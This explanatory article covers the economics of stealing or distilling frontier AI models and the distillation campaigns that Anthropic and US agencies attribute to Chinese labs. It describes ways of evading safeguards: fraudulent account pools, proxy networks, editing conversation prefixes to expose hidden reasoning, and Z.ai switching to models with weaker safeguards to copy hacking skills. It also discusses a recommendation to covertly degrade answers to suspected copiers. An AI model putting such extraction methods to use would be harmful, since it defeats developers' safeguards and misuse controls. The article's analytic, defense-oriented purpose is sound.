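# Why frontier AI models and their training data are stolen or copied, and what that does to security spending

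## What can be taken from an AI lab, and what it is worth

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, the leading labs, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs spend billions of dollars a year on this work, and much of what they produce is information: very large files of numbers, collections of worked examples, computer code, and the experience of their engineers. Because this information costs far less to copy than to produce, rival companies, governments and criminals have a reason to copy it, and the labs have a reason to spend money on stopping them.

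How strong those reasons are depends on what is taken. Some of it will run on rented chips almost immediately, while other material is useless to anyone who doesn't already have a data center and the staff to run it.

### How a model is made

Training starts with pretraining. Engineers choose an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that will process text, and set its weights, the numbers used in those calculations, to random values. The training program then works through an enormous body of text. At each position, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards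 Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Pretraining produces a text predictor. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the predictor into a useful assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. People write sample answers, compare pairs of answers and draw up scoring rubrics, and the developer adjusts the model's weights toward the answers people preferred, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also build RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. For example, the model might have to repair a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. The model attempts the task repeatedly, and training reinforces whatever led to a high score.

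The developer then deploys the model by loading the finished weights onto servers and selling access through an app or an API, which lets customers' programs send billed requests to the model. Customers receive the text the model generates but have no access to the file containing the weights.

### Weights, outputs, data and know-how

A model's weights are the most obvious target. A study of AI security by RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, singled them out because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though these figures are now dated. A thief has to pay only for breaking in and getting the file out. Getting the file out is harder than it sounds, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and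 defenders can notice a transfer of that size.

A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough chips to run it. A competent engineer might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief doesn't need to train the model further or employ research staff, and the developer can't monitor what the stolen copy does or cut off a user who abuses it.

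Outputs are the cheapest asset to obtain, because the developer sells them. A copier opens an account, sends a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and here the term means doing so without the developer's permission unless the text says otherwise. The copier pays for API access and the extra training, which requires chips, some engineers and a starting model, which could be an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). The copy gains only some of the original's abilities. The most informative output is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, because it contains the method as well as the result. Developers often hide it from customers.

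Most pretraining text is hardly worth stealing. As RAND pointed out, developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a rival can do the same. The human-made data used in post-training is more worth stealing. It consists of examples, ratings, rubrics and tasks that people are paid to produce, and many of those people are specialists whose time is expensive. The data can be copied by downloading it, the files are small compared with a set of weights, and outside contractors often hold them too. Whoever takes the data needs a pretrained model and the chips to train it further, but can reuse the same examples to train later models.

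Know-how is the least clearly defined category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It finds such insights at every stage. Pretraining insights include architectures, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which are formulas for how much better a model gets with more computing power. Post-training insights include methods such as RLHF, and deployment insights include techniques that make a model faster or cheaper to run. Know-how also includes source code and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts, such as how far each correction may move the weights. In a wider sense, it includes the designs of custom AI chips and of the systems that join thousands of them together.

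Some of this knowledge is bulky, such as a full training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, and some of the most valuable insights are tiny. Their example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The expense lies in using the know-how. A training recipe is worth nothing without the chips, data and people to carry it out, and a chip design also needs a factory.

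### What the labs earn and where the money goes

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its run-rate revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

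Costs have also grown. Anthropic's operating expenses in that third quarter were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The largest part is compute, or computing power. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It then spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the figure for all of 2023 at $433 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

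Totals like these include the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor guide to what it costs to develop a model. Denain and Wu, also at Epoch AI, looked at research and development alone in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). They estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million (9.6%) went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Epoch AI projected OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2025 at around $9 billion.

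Final training runs also accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, so the pattern is not limited to one company. Both disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

These percentages are softer than the decimals suggest. The Chinese totals come from company documents, but Epoch AI pieced together OpenAI's from press reports, and the cost of the final runs is in every case an outside estimate. Denain and Wu got it by counting the arithmetic operations in a run and pricing the chip time:

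cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A hypothetical run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 11.2 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million on chips that have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, achieve 25% of that peak, and rent for $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves between 15% and 35% of peak and that an hour costs between $1.50 and $3, which puts the cost of the same run between $12 million and $56 million. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a final run's share of the arithmetic is larger than its share of the money. Still, no plausible correction would raise the final run's share from 10% to a majority. Few labs publish the split, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute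 allocation as one of three indicators the company has begun to share.

### Why know-how can be worth more than one model

If nine dollars in ten are spent finding out what works, someone who already knows can skip much of the search. For OpenAI in 2024, that would have saved at most about $4.5 billion. The true figure would be lower, because some of the money paid for research that only later models will use, and because a copier has to adapt any recipe to its own chips and data. Part of the value is in knowing what failed. A list of ideas that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones would save a rival months of work, and nobody can recover such a list by querying the finished model.

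A stolen weight file also contains the results of all that searching, ready to run. But it is only one model, and it starts to become outdated when its successor appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe know-how as a generative advantage, because its holder can apply it to each new generation of models. A rival that had obtained the core of RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained afterward more useful.

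Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. As a rough estimate based on that average, secrets that halved the compute a rival needed for training would be worth about eight months of lead time, which is how far one developer's models are ahead of another's.

A company that learns from the leaders can skip experiments, so companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their money on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, though Denain and Wu warn that this adjustment is too large. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and wide error bars. For now, the case for know-how rests on reasoning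 rather than spending data.

A stolen secret is valuable only to someone who can use it. Another lab can, but a criminal gang would have to sell it to someone who can. Some secrets stay valuable for years, others for only a few weeks before someone else discovers the same trick.

### The taker's calculation

A taker who weighs the matter coldly will compare the expected gain with the expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds and *V* the value of success. Let *C* be the cost of trying, *q* the chance of punishment and *F* the size of the penalty, counting fines, prison, lost business and lost access. The expected net gain is then

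*pV* − *C* − *qF*

Even if taking something from a lab would bring a net gain, it is worthwhile only if it beats the best alternative. The alternatives are to build a model, buy or license one, use an open-weight model, or rent access through an API like any other customer. Building is hard for a company short of compute. It can try to out-invent richer rivals, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with several new training and design methods, but Epoch AI points out that testing whether an idea works at scale itself takes a lot of compute. Using an open-weight model is easier, and these models trail the frontier by less than they used to. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in under a year.

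*V* has two components that behave differently. One is commercial value, which is the money a taker saves on development plus the money it earns by selling sooner. Selling sooner can be worth a lot. At a run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic sells about $6.75 billion of services a month, so a competitor that arrived one month earlier and diverted even 1% of that month's sales would collect $67 million. The developer may lose more than the taker gains, because a close substitute pushes down prices for everyone. In its filing, Anthropic put the effect of price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026 at about $600 million of revenue, which Nolan took as a possible sign of pressure from competitors. The filing does not connect those competitors with copying.

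Strategic value has no market price. A government may want a model for military planning, breaking into networks or sifting intelligence, or to study the systems an adversary relies on. It may also simply want to eliminate the adversary's lead, which is valuable to it even if the stolen model never earns money. Know-how is particularly appealing for strategic purposes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe better algorithms as a way for a country to offset a shortage of hardware.

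In this example, which uses invented numbers, a startup wants a stronger model for the coding assistant it sells. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and *V* is the extra profit over one year before the cost of obtaining the model.

| Option | *p* | *V* | *C* | *q* | *F* | *pV* − *C* − *qF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a leading lab's weights | 0.1 | 300 | 5 | 0.3 | 100 | −5 |
| Distill a leading lab's model | 0.8 | 100 | 15 | 0.1 | 50 | 60 |
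| Build a model | 0.5 | 300 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| License a model | 1 | 150 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Use an open-weight model | 1 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Rent access | 1 | 90 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The startup distills the model instead of stealing the weights. But distillation is worth only 15 more to it than its honest second choice, an open-weight model, so the developer can change the outcome without making distillation impossible. The startup will choose the open-weight model if better detection brings distillation's chance of success below 0.65. It will also do so, with no effort by the developer, if a new open-weight release is worth 70 to it instead of 50.

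If the thief in the first row is a government, its own courts will not punish it, so the *qF* term nearly disappears and the result for stealing the weights rises from −5 to 25. If the model is worth $2 billion to that government's armed forces and intelligence services, the result rises to 195. The lab's security and the thief's chance of success are the same in both cases.

The formula simplifies real cases. An attempt can partly succeed, a thief can get the file and still go to prison, and a person does not treat a 10% chance of ten years in jail as equivalent to a certain one-year sentence. *V* also shrinks when several rivals take the same thing. The formula is most useful for seeing which term a given defense affects.

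### Who takes, and what they want

RAND grades attackers by their capability, from amateurs up to the best-resourced states. Sorting them by what they want brings out different things.

States mainly want strategic value, though they also have some interest in helping their own companies. They can wait for years and can place or recruit people inside a lab. The penalty they fear is diplomatic. A capable state can use any of the four assets.

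Rival labs already have chips, data and staff, and a competitor's weights would be awkward to sell as a product because the lab's own engineers could see that they were stolen. Know-how suits rivals far better because it is hard to detect once it has been used in their next model. They usually get it by hiring the people who have it, which is legal as long as the recruits don't bring trade secrets (information that the law protects because it is valuable, kept secret and reasonably guarded). A large company also has a lot to lose in court, so *F* is high.

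Startups and smaller developers are likely to distill other companies' models. They want a good product soon but can't afford years of experiments, and they can buy a model's outputs with a credit card. Many also have few assets that a court could seize.

Criminals want quick cash. Few could train a model, so they would want training recipes only to sell them. Personal records and training data are easier to make money from, because a gang can ransom or auction them. Criminals could also use stolen weights to run a model that helps with fraud or hacking, with no developer monitoring how it is used.

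An engineer who downloads files before leaving the lab may want a better job, a company of their own or a payment from someone else on this list. For that person, *C* is close to zero because the lab has already given them access and explained how the system works. But *F* falls on them personally, since they could lose their career and savings and possibly spend years in prison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated ways of getting know-how from people, including recruitment and careless talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

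## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. During 2026, Anthropic and the US government between them accused eight Chinese developers of it. The alleged targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers, and the Chinese government rejects the charge.

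### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The student's developer starts by choosing prompts that require a skill the student lacks, since it learns little from questions it already answers well. A team that wants a better coding agent might gather real bug reports and have the teacher write several thousand more in the same style. The team then sends them all to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning traces if it can get them.

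Then the team filters what it has collected. It runs the programs against tests, compares the math results with known solutions, and throws out refusals and near-duplicates.

The usual way to train on what remains is supervised learning, which repeats the next-token exercise of pretraining with the teacher's answer as the text. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

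*L* = −(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over all *t* tokens. If the student gives that token a 20% chance, the token contributes 1.61 to the sum. At 80%, it contributes 0.22. Over billions of tokens, the student comes to write much as the teacher does, including the order in which it tackles a problem.

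A company that owns the teacher model can record the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, and the student can learn from these which alternatives were nearly as good. An outsider usually gets only the finished text, so it needs more examples to compensate.

The teacher model can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to the same problem, the teacher scores each one against a rubric, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The teacher does the job of the paid human raters in RLHF. Grading is cheap because a score takes only a few tokens. The copying is also harder to detect afterward because the student trains on its own answers rather than the teacher's.

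Distillation is legitimate in itself. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The lab owns both models, so it breaks no contract and deceives nobody. The disputed campaigns use the same calculations, but without the consent of the teacher model's owner, and, according to the accusers, the copiers hid who they were. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the accused firms could not have been ordinary customers whatever they planned to do with the answers.

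### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million, or nearly four-fifths of the total, to MiniMax.

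The companies were after different things. Anthropic said MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot targeted a wider range of capabilities, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek made few requests but chose them well. It asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning, had it grade answers against rubrics, and asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted those replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

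Anthropic compared IP addresses, examined request metadata, and looked for shared infrastructure to link the traffic to particular companies. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods, and Anthropic said it had traced them to specific researchers. Metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans, and detected that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

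Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but it published its conclusions without the logs behind them, so outsiders cannot check the matching. The account total is also hard to interpret because the labs reached Claude through proxy networks, which resell access and hide who is using it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single account may therefore have served many people, and sorting their requests requires judgment. Traces of a lab's employees show that they used Claude, but how the lab used the answers has to be inferred from the repetitive, narrowly aimed prompts. The MiniMax evidence is the hardest to explain innocently, because an ordinary programmer has no reason to switch models at the same time as thousands of other accounts.

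Anthropic also had a stake in how people read its findings. According to a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai, the announcement doubled as an argument for US export controls on AI chips. Readers therefore have more reason to be careful with Anthropic's claims about what the copying meant for Chinese progress than with its counts.

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company whose AI lab makes the Qwen models. Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Three months later, in *Detecting and countering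 misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic put the Alibaba figure above 151 million and accused seven labs in all.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu in China) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
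| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times February's total. Better detection could explain part of the rise, and the periods differ too much to compare the totals directly. Still, the Alibaba traffic alone peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Anthropic also described new sources of training material. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training, so that people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were reading Claude's answers. If that is right, the labs got realistic prompts for free and could use each answer both to serve the customer and to train their models. Xiaomi, the electronics maker, allegedly replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude.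 SenseTime, the seventh lab, bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged. Anthropic said that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

This kind of copying can also anger a developer's own customers, because the forwarded requests sent their secrets to an American company. Anthropic reported seeing live passwords from major Chinese firms, and surveillance footage loaded by someone it judged likely to have ties to the Chinese military. Caixin put the alleged misuse of Chinese users' data in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). For a developer whose customers include state bodies, angering them may be a bigger risk than a ban on its Claude accounts.

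### The advisory from three US agencies

On September 8, 2026, two days before Anthropic's second report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six named developers of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

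| Developer | Period given | American models named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The agencies name StepFun, which Anthropic's reports do not, but leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies and Anthropic describe much the same target skills, repeatedly mentioning reasoning, software engineering and agentic work. DeepSeek also sought legal and creative writing, and Alibaba wanted better customer service dialogue.

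According to the agencies, the developers sent requests by several routes at once so that no single American company could see the whole campaign. Some requests went through the labs' own APIs, some through cloud providers that resell the models, and some through aggregators, which offer many models behind one interface and strip out details about the user. Others went through the gray market of proxy networks, or "transfer stations."

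The agencies judged that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness." This judgment is uncertain, and it doesn't imply that the government ordered or paid for them. But awareness alone may be enough to affect a company's decision to copy a model. If its own government knows and does nothing, the company has little to fear from its own courts, so almost all of the penalty it expects would come from abroad.

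The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than Anthropic made. How much the student models gained is a separate and harder question, which can't be answered from a list of the models queried.

Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three existed. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive license, so learning from its outputs needs no fake accounts. These oddities don't undermine the central allegation, which fits what Anthropic reported from its own servers, but they suggest that the lists mix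 different kinds of use and that each entry should be checked separately.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment on the June letter, and quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder."

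The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, and the agencies agree. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), American officials and executives object to the volume and targeting of the campaigns. The ministry's reply, as reported, doesn't address the fake accounts.

The charge of a double standard is stronger. American labs built their models on other people's writing, often without asking. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic itself agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at around $3,000 each. It weakens any claim that the labs have always respected the owners of their training material, though it doesn't make fraudulent accounts acceptable.

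### What the answers cost

API providers charge by the token, with one price for input (the prompt) and a higher one for output (the answer). Suppose an exchange has 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, and that the prices are $3 and $15 per million tokens. The cost per exchange is then

1,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.033

At 3.3 cents each, the 16 million exchanges of the February disclosure cost about $530,000. DeepSeek's share would have been about $5,000.

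The token counts are guesses, and long reasoning traces could easily contain ten times as many tokens. Coding agents also raise the total, because each new request may resend the whole conversation and large parts of a program. The table shows how these possibilities change the total, alongside the September counts.

| Input and output tokens per exchange | Cost per exchange | 16 million exchanges | 190 million exchanges |
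|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 2,000 | $0.033 | $0.53 million | $6.3 million |
| 50,000 and 2,000 | $0.18 | $2.9 million | $34 million |
| 10,000 and 20,000 | $0.33 | $5.3 million | $63 million |

The prices are also assumptions, chosen to suit a mid-priced model. Anthropic's Opus models, the main targets in its September report, are more expensive. Doubling both prices would double every figure in the table.

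Several things reduce the actual cost. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Providers base the flat monthly fee on typical usage, so an account that runs at its limit all day gets its tokens far below the API price. If a $200 subscription allowed 20,000 of the small exchanges a month, 16 million of them would take 800 account-months and cost $160,000 instead of $530,000. Proxy networks can pay even less. Anthropic says they open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys, in which case the charges go to the owners of those cards and keys.

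Training the student adds little to the cost. Sixteen million exchanges of 3,000 tokens come to 48 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. A student that uses 30 billion weights per token would therefore need about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations for one pass through the data. That is roughly 9,700 chip-hours, or $19,000, on the hypothetical $2-an-hour chips used earlier to price a training run. Reinforcement learning with a teacher as grader costs much more, because the student has to generate many attempts at each problem. Every team also pays for runs that fail, and the engineers who choose prompts and filter answers may well cost more than the chips.

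Even so, these amounts are small for the companies involved. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $430,000 at the lowest rate in the table, or 0.3% of the $141 million it spent on R&D compute, a figure Denain and Wu took from its listing documents.

In the advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But at 3.3 cents each, 30 million exchanges would have added only about $1 million. If the agencies are right about the copying, the $5.6 million mainly leaves out the money American labs had spent building models that could give such answers.

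### Selling the answers and guarding them

A developer can sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret, but it has to give customers the outputs because they are the product. A worked solution that Claude writes for a programmer is also a good training example for another model. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) considers what this means for investors and asks how defensible a frontier lab's advantage is.

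The distillers' payments don't matter to the developer. At 3.3 cents an exchange, all 190 million exchanges in the September report would have brought in $6.3 million, about as much as Anthropic earned in 40 minutes at its October run rate. Anthropic would gladly refuse these customers if it could identify them.

Raising prices doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a set of 16 million exchanges is worth $100 million to a rival. To cancel out that gain, the developer would have to charge $6.25 an exchange, about 190 times the 3.3 cents. It would have to charge honest customers the same, and they would leave long before the price got that high. A developer can instead keep its best model off the open market, and Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. But the developer then gives up most of the sales it could have made from that model.

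Even perfect checks on customers would not close the gap entirely, because answers keep circulating after the sale, as in the alleged trade in logged transcripts. The original customer may not know that anyone has kept a copy.

### What the defenses cost honest customers

Detection comes first because most other measures depend on it. Anthropic has built classifiers that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary, and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. A prompt that may be innocent on its own is much harder to explain as ordinary use when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at one narrow skill.

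Individual accounts can look ordinary. In one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many people use a chatbot. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts back to one organization and act against them together, which works better than banning them one at a time. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

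Any detector will flag some honest customers, and even a low error rate will flag many of them because they far outnumber distillers. If 25,000 of a service's 5 million accounts belong to distillers, a classifier that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 22,500 distillers and 24,875 honest customers. More than half of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. The signals that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching, such as a new account that goes straight to maximum usage, would also flag a startup on the day its product becomes popular.

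What happens to those 24,875 customers depends on the response. An identity check is fairly mild, since an honest customer loses some time and privacy. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. The burden falls partly on students and small companies, who may have the least patience for the checks and the fewest documents to show. A proxy network that deals in false identities will still get past some of them.

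Hiding the reasoning affects every customer, flagged or not. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, which makes a saved transcript less useful for training another model. But an engineer trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file would also want the full trace. Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that led up to Claude's reasoning, because attackers use such edits to expose that reasoning. Honest developers sometimes edit long conversations too, for example to remove material the model no longer needs.

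Companies have not reliably kept their models' reasoning hidden, either. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot recovered reasoning traces it had meant to withhold. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

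The agencies' most troubling recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. A copier who is banned knows to open another account, but one who receives slightly spoiled answers may train on them without noticing. An innocent customer who trips the detector also gets spoiled answers and, unlike a banned customer, does not know there is anything to appeal. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to spot such countermeasures. A small business that asks Claude to review a contract has no such checks, so the altered answer could mislead the customer but not the copier. In February, Anthropic said it was developing measures to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. That is the right aim, but it is hard to achieve when both groups want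 the same thing from the answer.

Making each exchange more expensive does little to deter copying, because the answers cost so little to begin with. Defenses do more good if they make it harder to collect a usable set of answers or make the set less valuable. Even so, a detector that blocked half of a very large campaign might leave the copier with enough answers to be useful. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected.

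Anthropic reports one clear success in stopping a distillation attempt. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Z.ai's researchers then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

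## What DeepSeek and Moonshot gained from distillation

The number of exchanges shows how much the Chinese labs asked for, but it is poor evidence of how much their models improved. Outsiders can't see the labs' training data, and the labs have also published their own methods, which researchers elsewhere now use. The most information is available about DeepSeek, which has described its training in detail and stated what it cost.

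### The $5.6 million figure

The price comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
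| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are believable. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips with the peak speed assumed in the earlier examples would need about 2.6 million hours at 35% of that peak, the top of Denain and Wu's range. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated 2.5 million with a different formula.

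Both checks cover a single training run. DeepSeek warned that the total excludes its earlier research and its test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. If V3's training used the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), the full compute bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3's pretrained base and released it in January 2025. R1 cost another $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 each (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

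The table weakens the objection by the NSA, CISA and FBI that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the cost of distilled data. Pretraining accounts for 96% of that figure, and DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books. Copying other models' answers would mostly have saved DeepSeek money on things the figure excludes, such as failed experiments and human-written examples. DeepSeek could therefore have reported about $5.6 million whether it had copied a great deal or nothing.

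### What DeepSeek's accusers allege

In 2024, before R1 came out, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

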